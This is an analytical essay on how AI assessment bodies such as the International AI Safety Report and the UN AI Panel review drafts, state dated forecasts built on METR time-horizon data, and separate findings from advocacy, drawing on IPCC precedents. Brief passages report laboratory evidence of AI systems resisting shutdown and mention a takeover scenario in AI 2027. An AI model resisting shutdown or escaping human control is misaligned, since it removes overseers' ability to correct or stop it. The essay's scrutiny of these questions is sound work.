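Many people read the 2026 International AI Safety Report before publication. Bengio and colleagues name 24 senior advisers, 30 civil society organisations, 18 companies and about 70 informal reviewers, in addition to the government nominees on the Expert Advisory Panel. This is an impressive range of readers for a report with a little over 30 writers, and they probably caught many errors.

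None of these people had the job of checking what happened to the comments. The writers only had to incorporate them "where appropriate", and the report lists no review editors. The IPCC's Asia authors also decided for themselves which comments to act on, but at least two other people were supposed to check their decisions.

The reviewers are also less independent of the writers than their number suggests. Five of the 30 civil society organisations on the reviewer list, including the Carnegie Endowment and the Alan Turing Institute, employ someone on the writing team. This is not improper, since the field is small, but a review editor would want to know which comments came from the writers' colleagues.

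The comments and the writers' replies do not appear to be public. This matters more than it would for most scientific reports because AI companies reviewed a text about their own products. Readers cannot tell whether a company corrected a factual error or asked for gentler wording. With an IPCC report, they can look up what an oil-exporting government asked the authors to change.

Companies may be less frank if they know their comments will be published, and some will want to share confidential information. The secretariat could publish the log a month or two after the report and black out trade secrets, marking each redaction. A company's request to change a conclusion should never count as a trade secret.

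### The UN AI Panel's missing procedures

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI had even less time, with under four months between its first meeting and its preliminary report. The report does not appear to describe any review by outsiders. Members may well have shown drafts to colleagues, but if so, they have not explained whom they asked or what they did with the comments.

The UN AI Panel has no rules that require more. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, IPBES, a plenary of all member governments decides how authors prepare reports and what experts do. Tony Oweke writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that governments could not agree on detailed principles for the AI Panel and settled for a vague resolution. That left the Panel's bureau, which has at most five members, to write the rules. Oweke adds that the Panel's 40 members meet mostly online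 and that few of them know how the UN works.

The UN AI Panel's bureau could set a review procedure within weeks, whereas the IPCC needed its member governments to agree before it could change how it reviewed drafts. But the bureau's members also lead the work that reviewers would criticise. The Panel does not appear to have published finished review rules yet.

The September 2026 brief on the break-in at Hugging Face was a harder test than the preliminary report because its subject was so recent. According to the press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), the members also discuss what AI developers could learn from aviation and medicine, and wider research on whether people can keep control of AI agents. They define loss of control as a situation where people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system.

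The brief is labelled "advance unedited version", which at the UN usually means that editors and translators have not finished with a document. The label does not show that the science went unchecked, but the press release mentions no specialist outside the Panel who read the brief before publication.

There are small signs of haste. The press release prints one sentence of a member's quotation twice. More seriously, the Umeå researchers' objection about corporate oversight came only in October. An outside reviewer could have raised it before publication, when the members could still have answered it in the text.

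### How long it takes to answer comments

Answering review comments takes less time than people often assume, provided that authors do not treat every comment alike. If the UN AI Panel received 5,000 comments on a draft of its first full annual report, answering them at ten minutes each would take about 833 hours, or 21 hours for each of the 40 members. The IPCC received about seven times as many comments on its 2007 impacts volume. This would be a heavy workload for unpaid members with other jobs, but it is possible.

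The average is misleading, however. Anyone could grasp Saltz's comment in a few seconds, while Fowler's required somebody to find and read four papers. The InterAcademy Council's proposal to sort comments by importance would produce a budget more like this one, in which the numbers are only illustrative:

| Type of comment | Number | Minutes each | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editorial, no written reply | 2,400 | 1 | 40 |
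| Substantive, short reply | 2,100 | 5 | 175 |
| Significant, detailed reply | 500 | 30 | 250 |
| **Total** | **5,000** | | **465** |

Each member would then spend under 12 hours on comments, and the serious comments would get three times as long as before. Four review editors could sort all 5,000 comments at a minute each and spend ten minutes checking each of the 500 detailed replies against the new text, which would take about 42 hours per editor. The Panel would probably have to pay them, but the cost would be small for an international body.

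The work would be unevenly spread because comments cluster on disputed subjects, and the number of comments could grow quickly. In 2010, some people consulted by the InterAcademy Council's committee feared that campaigners would overwhelm an open review, and suggested requiring reviewers to supply evidence or citations. That requirement makes even more sense now that anyone can use an AI model to write thousands of plausible comments in an afternoon. Software can group the duplicates, but a person should decide which comments are significant.

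### What a fast report can leave out

An annual report can skip a second full round of review, written replies to editorial comments, and line-by-line approval by governments. It still needs at least one outside specialist for each major subject, a log of every substantive comment, and someone other than the authors to check the final text against that log. A review editor should check any number, date or source the authors add after the review closes, because the WWF citation was added to the Asia chapter at that stage.

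Three or four specialists could review a thematic brief over two or three days. The companies involved in an incident should see the factual account, but not the conclusions, and submit any corrections in writing. One review editor would be enough. A few weeks later, the Panel could publish the comments, invite more, and correct any errors they reveal in the brief. If an emergency left no time even for this, the Panel should state on the first page that no outside expert had reviewed the text.

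### Who appoints review editors, and what they can stop

Review editors are most independent when someone outside the project appoints them. Having the two AI bodies check each other would not work because Yoshua Bengio leads one and co-chairs the other. The UN secretariat is also a poor choice to appoint the Panel's editors, since governments wanted to confine it to administrative support. An international network of science academies could name a pool of perhaps eight editors for fixed terms, and all of them would publish their interests. The Chair of the International AI Safety Report could draw on the same pool.

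Review editors for AI assessments should have more power than an adviser, whose suggestions authors in a hurry will ignore, but less than a full veto, which lets the US National Research Council's review committee stop a report. A review editor could hold back a passage, but not the whole report, until the authors had answered a significant comment in writing. The hold would expire after ten working days for an annual report, or two for a brief. The authors could then publish the passage as they wished, with a note from the review editor beside it explaining what remained unresolved.

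This would have been enough in 2007. The Asia chapter team never dealt with Saltz's objection. Anyone required to write two sentences reconciling 100,000 square kilometres of ice with none would have had to look up where the figure came from.

The sign-off form should also change. Review editors would sign a list of the significant comments that authors had rejected or left open. An editor with nothing to list would have to state that in writing, which is more specific than answering "yes", and outsiders could check the statement against the published log.

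The UN AI Panel needs a separate procedure for minority views. Its disclaimer allows members to disagree with any point, but readers cannot tell how many members disagreed with a particular finding. The Panel could record beside each main conclusion how many members dissented and why. It should let members dissent anonymously, because some live under governments that might punish them for their opinions.

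A report does not automatically have to mention an outside reviewer's objection if the reviewer loses the argument. The InterAcademy Council's committee thought authors should consider all reasonable views but need not give them equal weight, or even describe them all in full. It wanted authors to document that they had considered a range of views, because people tend to put too much weight on their own. A review editor can decide whether the report should mention a disagreement by checking whether the reviewer has offered evidence that the authors cannot rebut in the log.

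### The case against strong review editors

The usual objection to holds is delay, because AI assessments are written for meetings with fixed dates, such as the Global Dialogue in May 2027, and lose much of their use if they arrive late. But Watkinson's dozen queries took the authors about a week, even though their chapter had the most comments in the volume. Time limits on holds would prevent longer delays, and authors who know that a review editor will read the log have a reason to answer comments properly the first time.

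Capture by powerful interests is a more troubling possibility. A government or company that could not influence 40 members might find it easier to influence one review editor, who could then obstruct an inconvenient finding while claiming to defend rigour. Outside appointment and published declarations of interest reduce this risk. Limiting editors' power also helps, because an editor who can demand an answer but cannot dictate the wording is less worth capturing. Two editors should agree before holding back a passage in an annual report, and they should publish their reasons.

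Strong review editors could also make a report too timid, since an editor who only checks citations will tend to remove warnings. India's comment on the draft summary rightly asked for the glacier claim to be sourced or deleted. But the same rule would remove much of what governments need to hear if it were applied to every risk from AI systems that do not exist yet. When a reviewer identifies a severe outcome missing from a passage, review editors should therefore also be able to hold the passage until the authors add the outcome or explain in the log why they did not.

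## Writing forecasts that carry dates

The sentence about Himalayan glaciers did the IPCC more harm than the other errors in its 2007 report, partly because it gave a year. A forecast with a date is easy to quote and check, and easy to ridicule if it is wrong. But AI assessments can't avoid dates, because governments want to know how long they have to prepare for systems that do not exist yet.

### Why 2035 was so easy to attack

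Most people who heard the claim could expect to be alive in 2035, and it was short enough to fit in a newspaper headline. Specialists could also test it without waiting until then. On 20 January 2010, the day the IPCC's leaders expressed regret, *Science* published online a letter by Cogley and colleagues (2010), *Tracking the Source of Glacier Misinformation*. They compared the claim with a published estimate of how fast the glaciers lost ice between 1960 and 1999. To disappear by 2035, the glaciers would have had to lose ice 25 times as fast from 1999 onwards.

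At the older rate, the ice would have lasted about 900 years, which is 25 times the 36 years from 1999 to 2035. Warming speeds up the loss, but no known process would speed it up 25-fold almost at once. Calculating from the thickness of the ice leads to much the same conclusion. A glacier 300 metres thick in 2007 would have had to thin by more than ten metres a year to disappear by 2035, but Himalayan glaciers were thinning by less than a metre a year on average.

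The story spread within days. By 22 January, a web search for "cogley glacier himalaya 2035" already returned 7,990 results (Kargel (2010), in *Himalayan glaciers are melting, mostly*). The Ashbrook Center's blog post *They're Calling it Glacier-Gate* (2010), published that month, mocked climate scientists for taking ten years to notice something so ridiculous. The columnist George Will went further in the *Washington Post* and used the error to cast doubt on the danger of global warming in general. Shah (2010), in *George Will's torrent of global warming misinformation continues with distortion of glacier data*, correctly replied that the evidence of widespread ice loss was strong, but that point was much less quotable.

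RealClimate (2010), a blog run by climate scientists, pointed out that the IPCC had sound projections of glacier decline in another volume of the same assessment. That volume had a 45-page chapter on snow and ice, written partly by leading glacier experts. Correcting the mistake in the Asia chapter meant deleting two sentences.

No calculation supported the "very high" likelihood in the 2035 sentence, and nobody was named as having made the forecast. The sentence still looked like a careful forecast because it included a likelihood and a condition (that the Earth kept warming at the current rate). The words "perhaps sooner" also allowed only for an earlier date, although 2035 was already too early.

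### Dates in the two AI reports

The writers of the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* added dated material deliberately. They worked with the OECD on four scenarios for 2030:

- **Progress stalls.** AI systems quickly do many tasks that take people hours, but they make errors and need a lot of human support.
- **Progress slows.** They are useful assistants that can use a computer and remember what matters, but cannot robustly learn new skills.
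- **Progress continues.** They work like expert collaborators and complete many professional tasks that take a person a month at a computer.
- **Progress accelerates.** They match or surpass people at cognitive work and can pursue broad goals on their own.

The OECD judged all four scenarios plausible and gave no probabilities. The range is useful for planning, but nobody can score it for accuracy, because almost anything that happens by 2030 will resemble one of the scenarios. The first can be partly checked, because it has progress levelling off after 2025. New models in early 2026 showed that this had not happened, so the next edition could drop the scenario or move its starting date.

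The report's forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and skilled amateur forecasters, are easier to score. The experts gave a 50% chance that AI models would solve 55% of undergraduate-level problems in the FrontierMath benchmark by 2027, and 75% by 2030. Their median estimate was that AI would use 7.4% of US electricity by the end of 2030.

The writers also cite a pilot study on whether AI research could speed up so much that six years of progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, would fit into two. AI forecasting experts gave this a 20% chance, and "superforecasters", generalists with strong records, gave it 8%. Showing both figures is good practice, since an average of 14% would have hidden the disagreement. The writers are less careful in the next sentence, which doesn't make clear whose estimates rose to 18% if AI outperformed human researchers on month-long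 projects. These must be the superforecasters' estimates, because the experts had started at 20%.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was vaguer in July 2026. Its members wrote that, if the length of software tasks AI can complete keeps doubling every four to seven months, AI agents "will soon complete tasks that currently take human programmers days or weeks". They gave no year, starting figure or success rate, so nobody could show the forecast to be wrong.

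### What the time-horizon trend predicts

The doubling rate comes from METR, which hires skilled people to do software tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the system completes at a stated success rate. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports horizons at 50% and 80% success, and the two can differ by a factor of ten.

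The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* uses the stricter standard. Its writers put the horizon at 30 minutes for 80% success, doubling about every seven months. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, then after *m* months it will be:

30 minutes × 2^(*m*/*d*)

A half-hour task length in February 2026, when the report was published, would grow in ten months to about 80 minutes if it doubled every seven months, or about 170 minutes if it doubled every four. Reaching eight hours, 16 times the starting length, would take four doublings, or 16 to 28 months.

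The half-hour figure was already old when the report came out. *tdko's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, reports that GPT-5 scored 25 minutes at 80% success in August 2025 (tdo, 2025). Starting from that date changes the answer considerably.

| Starting point, at 80% success | December 2026, doubling every 7 months | December 2026, doubling every 4 months | Eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
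| 30 minutes, February 2026 | 80 minutes | 170 minutes | June 2027 to June 2028 |
| 25 minutes, August 2025 | 2 hours | 6 hours 40 minutes | January 2027 to early 2028 |

Projecting from the August starting point also gives 45 to 70 minutes for February 2026. Measurements early that year put the best released models at a little over an hour, so readers of the report saw a figure roughly half the current one. The arithmetic was correct, and the writers needed only to print the measurement date beside the figure.

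Later comparisons are harder because the models became too capable for the test to measure reliably. Most of the tasks behind METR's original calculation took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026). By May, METR was warning that any horizon estimate above 16 hours was unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new round of evaluations that added much longer tasks.

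The technology writer Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives a horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% success for September 2026. This figure is a reconstruction from the leading models' scores on an index of many benchmarks, not a METR measurement. The trend from the February starting point predicts only 60 to 100 minutes for that month, so if the reconstruction is even roughly right, the forecast was too low by a factor of at least 16.

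But Naam argues that AI is much less capable than such figures suggest. The reconstruction is 133 times OpenAI's estimate of what its models can manage on real work inside the company, and 177 times Google's equivalent. Those ratios put the two companies' estimates at about 12 and 9 minutes, again at 80% success. Both are below the half-hour that the Safety Report gave in February.

The factor of 133 is a little unfair because it compares the best model from any company with OpenAI's models. When Naam compares models from the same company, the gap is a factor of 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google. Some of the remaining gap probably arises because METR times skilled contractors who are new to a project, while a company's own staff already know the code and would finish the same job faster.

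Most of the gap is probably real, however. METR's tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, while ordinary work is full of unclear goals and missing information. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in *MIT Technology Review*. A forecast about "software tasks" that omits these limits will mislead readers even if the trend holds.

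METR's estimate of how fast time horizons double is more robust than its estimates of the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% regardless of how the analysis handled uncertainty about how long people take to complete the tasks. But a systematic error in those human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is about 1.2 doublings, enough to shift a forecast date by five to eight months. A statistical mistake that METR corrected in March 2026 had a smaller effect. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) reports that the correction cut recent 50% horizons by up to 20%. That moved any date based on them by one or two months.

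Equal steps on METR's scale may also differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rises steadily with length. Going from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though each is a tenfold increase. The Safety Report extrapolated from the top of the easier range, near 30 minutes.

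In the range "four to seven months", seven months is the long-run average doubling time and four is close to the recent pace, but the range is easy to misread as a margin of error. The AI safety researcher Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, put the doubling time at about 210 days over the long run, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. A forecaster has to decide which pace will continue, and should tell readers which one they chose.

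### AI 2027 and its revisions

The best-known dated forecast about AI, *AI 2027*, came from outside any official body. The AI Futures Project, a small non-profit led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, published the scenario in April 2025. It describes, month by month, how AI systems learn to do all the coding at a leading company in early 2027 and then speed up AI research until they far surpass people by the end of that year. In one of its two endings, AI kills nearly everyone in 2030, and in the other, developers slow down and keep control.

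*AI 2027* leaned heavily on time horizons. Its authors have called METR's benchmark "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. They expected the doubling time to keep shrinking, so their curve was much steeper than METR's.

The scenario was specific enough for readers to check within months. Under tdo's August 2025 post on GPT-5, one commenter noted that the curve reached four hours at 80% success by the end of the year, whereas GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes. Another noted that the scenario had models scoring 85% on SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software faults, by the end of August. The best score was about 75%.

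The title of AI 2027 caused a separate problem, because most of the authors thought the key events would more likely than not come after 2027, even though they considered it the most likely single year. Kokotajlo's own median was 2028. In November 2025 he said progress had been somewhat slower than in the scenario and his estimate was now around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. At the end of December the group published a new model that forecast full automation of coding in the early 2030s. In spring 2026 they shortened their estimates again, after new AI models did better than they had expected.

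Forecasters ought to revise their dates when their views change, but this revision looked bad in the press. In January 2026 the *Guardian* reported that a leading expert had delayed the date on which AI might destroy humanity, and *Inc.* wrongly reported that Kokotajlo had predicted this for 2027. He and his co-authors published a long correction explaining what they had believed and when, but it surely reached fewer people than the headlines did.

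Naam's criticism is more useful because he tests the forecast without attacking the forecasters' motives. By his calculation, the original scenario implied horizons 111 times as long as OpenAI's internal estimate and 114 times as long as Google's. He adds that the forecasters are honest and have often been strikingly accurate. An assessment body should welcome this kind of criticism, and it will get more of it if it publishes numbers that critics can test.

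### Forecasts that proved too slow

*AI 2027* might suggest that AI forecasters usually expect too much too soon. Several recent forecasts went wrong in the other direction.

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has since joined METR, predicted that the best 50% time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with the middle 60% of her estimates between 15 and 40 hours. The best model's time horizon was then about five hours. In February, METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months after the previous record-holder. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), published on 5 March, she raised her forecast to more than 100 hours. She was cautious about METR's estimate because its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the model had solved 14 of the test suite's 19 tasks that take people longer than eight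 hours at least once.

| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | 4 hours at 80% success by the end of 2025 | 25 minutes in August 2025; a little over an hour in early 2026 |
| Fast scenario that Greenblatt had thought plausible for 2025 | 8 hours at 50% success by August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Cotra, January 2026 | 24 hours at 50% success by the end of 2026 | About 12 hours by February; forecast raised to over 100 |
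| *Think Fast*, using data to April 2026 | 7 minutes without written reasoning by 2028; 30 minutes by the end of the decade | Probably 15 to 40 minutes by September 2026 |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | 55% on FrontierMath by 2027; 75% by 2030 | 97.6% on the hardest tier in September 2026 |

The fourth forecast concerned how much AI systems can do without writing out intermediate steps, which matters for safety because people can monitor written reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, by the forecasters themselves, reports that the model probably reached the level they had forecast for the end of the decade about five months after their data ended. GPT-6 Astra's FrontierMath score comes from *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), published by the Chinese outlet QbitAI. The experts had forecast scores on easier problems than those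 in the hardest tier, so models have almost certainly passed their 2030 figure more than four years early.

Five forecasts are too few to show a general bias. The two that were too fast were about 2025, and events in 2026 overtook the three that were too slow, so a body that corrected for the last error could easily have made the opposite one. A forecast that is too slow may also leave a government without safeguards, and by then few people will remember who made the forecast, whereas one that is too fast embarrasses its authors on a known date.

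### Drafting rules and what they cost

A dated forecast should have a range and a probability. Readers can judge how surprising 100 hours would be if the forecast was "between 15 and 40 hours, with 60% confidence", but not if it was "about 24 hours". Asking a panel of experts for such figures takes several weeks, and the results can look more scientific than they are. If the experts split into camps, the report should give each camp's figure. A body that publishes twenty forecasts with 80% ranges should expect about four to miss, and should say so when it publishes them, because saying it afterwards sounds like an excuse.

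A forecast's conditions need to be observable. "If current trends continue" is a poor condition because the forecaster can later decide that they didn't continue. "If the horizon at 80% success keeps doubling at least every seven months on METR's tasks" is clumsy, but an outsider can check it. Each added condition makes a forecast harder to prove wrong but less useful to a minister, so one or two should be enough.

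Readers should also know **who made the forecast**. The Safety Report handled this fairly well by naming the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute. Naming individual forecasters makes them think harder and lets readers check how their earlier forecasts turned out. It also exposes them to the kind of coverage Kokotajlo received, so some good forecasters will refuse to be named. An assessment body could let forecasters choose between signing their own names and joining a named group with a published method.

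**A date for scoring** is the rule authors are most likely to resist, since it guarantees some public failures. Annual reports can easily follow it by opening each edition with a page on how the last edition's forecasts turned out. The forecast also needs a fallback in case the measure stops working. Cotra's forecasts of 24 hours and later 100 hours both exceeded the 16 hours that METR's tasks could reliably measure in May, so nobody could have scored either without longer tasks.

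Finally, someone who did not write the summary should **check its wording against the chapter**. The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* has several mismatches that such a check would have caught:

- In the list of key developments, AI agents "reliably" complete some half-hour tasks. In the chapter they succeed 80% of the time, which the writers say is probably too low for many professional uses.
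- The key information on 2030 has AI systems completing tasks of several days if progress continues, with no success rate. At 50% success, the best model passed a full working day in the month the report came out. At 80%, it was at about an hour.
- The same summary has the computing power used to train the largest models growing 125-fold by 2030. In the chapter, the current trend gives growth of about 3,000 times. The two figures may have different starting dates or assumptions, but the writers do not explain the difference.

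This check costs perhaps a day for a report of that size. It also makes headlines longer, which press officers will dislike.

### One forecast rewritten

The UN AI Panel's sentence about tasks that take "days or weeks" is a good candidate for revision. The version below is one way to apply these rules. Its horizons and dates come from the figures above, but its probabilities are only illustrative.

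> In February 2026, a leading AI agent succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled newcomer to the project 12 hours. The true figure could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. If this task length doubles every four to seven months, it will reach 40 hours, a working week, between September 2026 and February 2027. Because the starting figure is so uncertain, we put the chance of reaching 40 hours at 50% by the end of 2026 and 85% by the end of 2027. If we require 80% success, the same trend reaches 40 hours between late 2027 and early 2029. These figures apply to self-contained tasks that a computer can mark. Agents do much worse on most real work. The five members named below made this forecast on 1 July 2026, and we will score it in January 2028 using METR's measurements. If METR cannot measure tasks of this length, we will report the forecast as unscored.

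The rewritten forecast is about eight times as long as the original. Most of it belongs in the chapter, and the summary needs only one sentence: "If recent trends continue, AI agents will probably succeed half the time at self-contained, week-long software tasks by the end of 2027." The rewrite also shows how vague "soon" was, since it could have meant any date from September 2026 to early 2029, depending on the success rate.

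### Whether vague forecasts are safer

If the IPCC had written that Himalayan glaciers might disappear "in the coming decades", it would probably have avoided a scandal, because nobody could have calculated how fast the ice would have to melt. The claim would still have been wrong, but a cautious secretariat might conclude that it should leave dates out.

A vague forecast protects its authors less than it seems to, because other people supply the missing date. A reader worried about AI can take "soon" to mean next year, and a critic can wait a year and then announce that nothing happened. Newspapers misreported the date *AI 2027* gave for human extinction, even though it was in the text. A body that has published its own date range can at least point to it when others misstate the forecast.

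A panel also cannot build a reputation for accuracy with vague forecasts such as "soon", because they cannot be scored. After three editions of scored forecasts, a government would know whether the panel's "80% likely" deserves trust. Officials have to decide when to fund a testing laboratory or bring a law into force, and if the assessors don't give them a range of dates, they will take a date from a company or a campaign group.

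When assessors have little basis for dating an event, they should write that they cannot date it and describe what they would expect to see first. For example, they have little basis for naming a year in which AI systems might escape human control, and a range of "2027 to never" is too wide to be useful. They could instead name an earlier sign, such as agents completing month-long research projects without help, and governments could tie their plans to that.

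## Separating assessment from advocacy

Governments that read a forecast about AI will soon ask the forecasters what to do about it. The IPCC requires its work to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". Its reports can calculate how far emissions would have to fall to limit warming to 2°C, and compare a carbon tax with other ways of getting there, but they must not recommend that governments aim for 2°C or adopt the tax.

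The rule depends on separating facts from values. How much warming is too much depends partly on how people weigh flooded coasts against cheap energy, and climatologists have no special authority on that question. Governments that disagree about it can still use the same report.

### How the IPCC's leaders appeared to break the rule

In September 2008 Rajendra Pachauri, the IPCC's chairman, urged people to give up meat one day a week to help the climate. The following August, the news agency AFP asked whether he supported campaigners who wanted to cut atmospheric carbon dioxide to 350 parts per million, well below its level at the time. He replied that he could not take a position as chairman, because the IPCC makes no recommendations, but that he fully supported the goal "as a human being". Although he had stated the rule correctly, the news was still that the head of the IPCC backed the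 target.

The InterAcademy Council's committee heard many complaints of this kind. *Climate change assessments* reports that questionnaire respondents' main worries about communication were the IPCC's slow response to errors and statements by its leaders that sounded like advocacy. The committee agreed that spokespeople had not always kept to the mandate. It also doubted that disclaimers like Pachauri's were effective, because audiences may mistake a representative's opinion for the official position however it is worded.

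The committee saw further problems in relying on the chairman as the IPCC's main spokesperson. Audiences could forget that hundreds of scientists had worked on the report, and one person could not always answer the press in time. The committee recommended guidelines on who may speak for the IPCC, and training for several leaders. It also suggested that the IPCC approve press release text while finalising each summary, since the assessment reports had come out without press releases. In 2005 a consultancy had already proposed authorising several speakers and limiting what they could say.

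In May 2011 member governments accepted guidance that divided up the speaking roles, as the IPCC (2011) records:

- The chair and vice-chairs speak about the organisation, its procedures and the synthesis reports.
- The co-chairs of each working group speak about their own volume, and can bring in authors who know the subject better.
- Other authors answer journalists as research scientists, and should explain that they do not represent the IPCC.
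- A senior communications manager takes the first call from the media and coordinates the replies.

Official speakers must stay within the published reports, and the co-chairs approve press releases about their own volumes. Everyone may still express personal views, but they should make clear when they are doing so, and should not appear under an IPCC title in other organisations' reports. Under the guidance, senior leaders should take the most care, because the public often doesn't distinguish between a person's different roles.

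The guidance sets no penalty for leaders who ignore it. When Pachauri resigned in 2015, for unrelated reasons, he wrote that protecting the planet was "my religion and my dharma". Critics of the IPCC widely quoted the line.

### Yoshua Bengio as chair and campaigner

Besides his roles at the two AI bodies and LawZero, Bengio campaigns publicly on AI risk. In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. In 2024 he backed a California bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of such systems. In October 2025 he signed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it.

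In a speech at the UN in September 2025, Maria Ressa, Bengio's co-chair at the UN AI Panel, launched an appeal for enforceable international "red lines" on AI by the end of 2026. Bengio also signed it. Five months later, both joined the panel, which is not allowed to recommend policy.

Some critics think Bengio's campaigning has affected the Panel's work. Eryk Salvaggio, who researches AI and the humanities at Cambridge, argues in Tech Policy Press that Bengio's concern with existential risk is visible even in the Panel's definition of AI. Tucker and colleagues complain more mildly that readers cannot tell whether catastrophic risk is prominent because of the evidence or because of who sits on the Panel. In climate science, the Cambridge geographer Ulf Büntgen warned in 2024 that researchers' activism could damage public trust in their work.

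Others think that expertise and conviction can't be separated. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis, because how much evidence they should demand depends on how bad a mistake would be. Members of the UN AI Panel made such a judgement when they decided to include laboratory evidence of AI systems resisting shutdown in an executive summary. Stuart Capstick and other climate researchers went further in 2022 and defended civil disobedience by scientists, partly because it shows the public how urgent the scientists think the problem is.

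At the launch of the Panel's report on 1 July 2026, Bengio said that he and Ressa were active in policy debates outside the UN because scientists' voices matter. But inside the Panel, he wanted to keep truth apart from preferences because "when they mix, the truth gets distorted", according to an automatic UN transcript. He cited the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example.

A panel of neutral experts is impossible, as Rudner shows, because anyone who has studied AI risk for years will have opinions about it. But a chair can choose whether to campaign. The InterAcademy Council's committee suggested that the IPCC look for signs of a "fixed position" in candidates' speeches and articles, and balance strong views against each other. By that standard, Bengio's campaigning is a bigger problem for the International AI Safety Report, where he has ultimate responsibility for the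 text, than for the UN AI Panel, where he is one of 40 members.

### How the message grew stronger at the launch

Most people learned about the report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from texts that the Panel's 40 members did not write together. The United Nations (2026) issued a press release with statements by both co-chairs and two UN officials. Secretary-General António Guterres opened the press conference with a speech (United Nations, *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel*, 2026). UN News summarised the day in *The science is here*. The co-chairs also wrote a joint letter, which Salvaggio quotes. The table compares these texts with the Panel's report.

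| Subject | In the report | At the launch |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the risks | "Considerable", alongside "enormous" potential benefits | "Too high" for societies, security and "our species" (Ressa, press release) |
| Catastrophe | Weak risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes" | Science "cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm (Bengio, press release) |
| Control | Reliable methods for controlling highly autonomous systems "are lacking" | People "do not control these systems" (co-chairs' letter) |
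| Timing | Governments must decide on thin evidence or risk waiting too long | "Do not wait" (Guterres, speech) |
| AI agents | Will soon do tasks that take programmers days or weeks, if the recent pace continues | Same forecast, without the condition (UN News) |
| Agreement | No member has to endorse every point | "The minimum we all agree on" (Ressa, press conference) |

Ressa's "too high" departs most clearly from the mandate. Scientists can estimate a risk, but whether it is too high depends on what people are willing to accept, which Bengio calls a preference. His own statement is more careful, though nobody could guarantee the safety of most other powerful technologies either. In the report, the members had used similar words to make the narrower point that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions.

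Guterres holds a political office and is free to give governments advice. He also left before the co-chairs presented the findings, out of respect for the Panel's independence. In February he had introduced the Panel with the slogan "Less hype, less fear", according to an AFP story on SpaceDaily. But in July the press release put his advice next to the Panel's findings. He urged leaders to act "without delay" and said the report's message was that "the cost of waiting is rising". UN News (2026) attributes that last remark to Ressa, so readers can't be sure whether it came from a politician or a co-chair. Another UN page, UN India's *AI explained*, has the subtitle "Why the world needs to act now".

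At the press conference, reporters pushed the co-chairs for recommendations. Al Jazeera's correspondent asked why the Panel had not taken a position on an international body to check new models before release. Bengio answered that making recommendations was not the Panel's role and would politicise its work. Ressa added that the report was usable "in Washington and Beijing and Manila" because it made no recommendations. AFP's correspondent objected that the IPCC had spent decades describing climate change and "it didn't work".

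The co-chairs struggled to keep to this line for a whole press conference. Ressa said the world needed governments with courage. When a reporter asked how to fill the gaps in the evidence, she named three things that would help, including access to AI systems for independent evaluators. She also said she was speaking "not as a panel chair" and told journalists to take the matter to the public if governments failed to act. Pachauri had tried the same kind of disclaimer in 2009, and Ressa made hers at the Panel's own event.

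Parts of the report are prescriptive too. The Panel's members call a move from moderating content to regulating the systems behind it the "most urgent governance shift required". They write that a Global Fund on AI, which Guterres had proposed, may help poorer countries, and that a UN-based platform is a "promising option" for talks between developers, governments and scientists. These last two suggestions favour the UN, which hosts the Panel. The members could have made the point about content moderation without prescribing anything: "Rules that cover only individual posts leave in place the systems that target and amplify them. Governments that want to reduce manipulation can regulate the posts, the systems or both."

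Journalists then simplified the message further. Ressa told them that AI systems had resisted shutdown "in laboratory settings", a qualifier the report also includes. Rudaw, a Kurdish news network, left it out of the opening of its story. The Panel can't control press coverage, but it can keep such qualifiers in its own publicity.

### Disputes over the Panel's emphasis and language

Tucker and colleagues complain that the inequalities and everyday harms of existing AI systems get less attention than catastrophic risk. Their complaint is truer of the launch than of the report. Of the three paragraphs on risk in the executive summary, only the second concerns catastrophe. The first covers present harms, such as AI-generated images of child abuse and deaths linked to chatbots that flatter their users, and the third covers inequality. But in the press release, both co-chairs warned of catastrophe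 or danger to the human species, while Amandeep Gill, a UN official, was the one who spoke about inequality.

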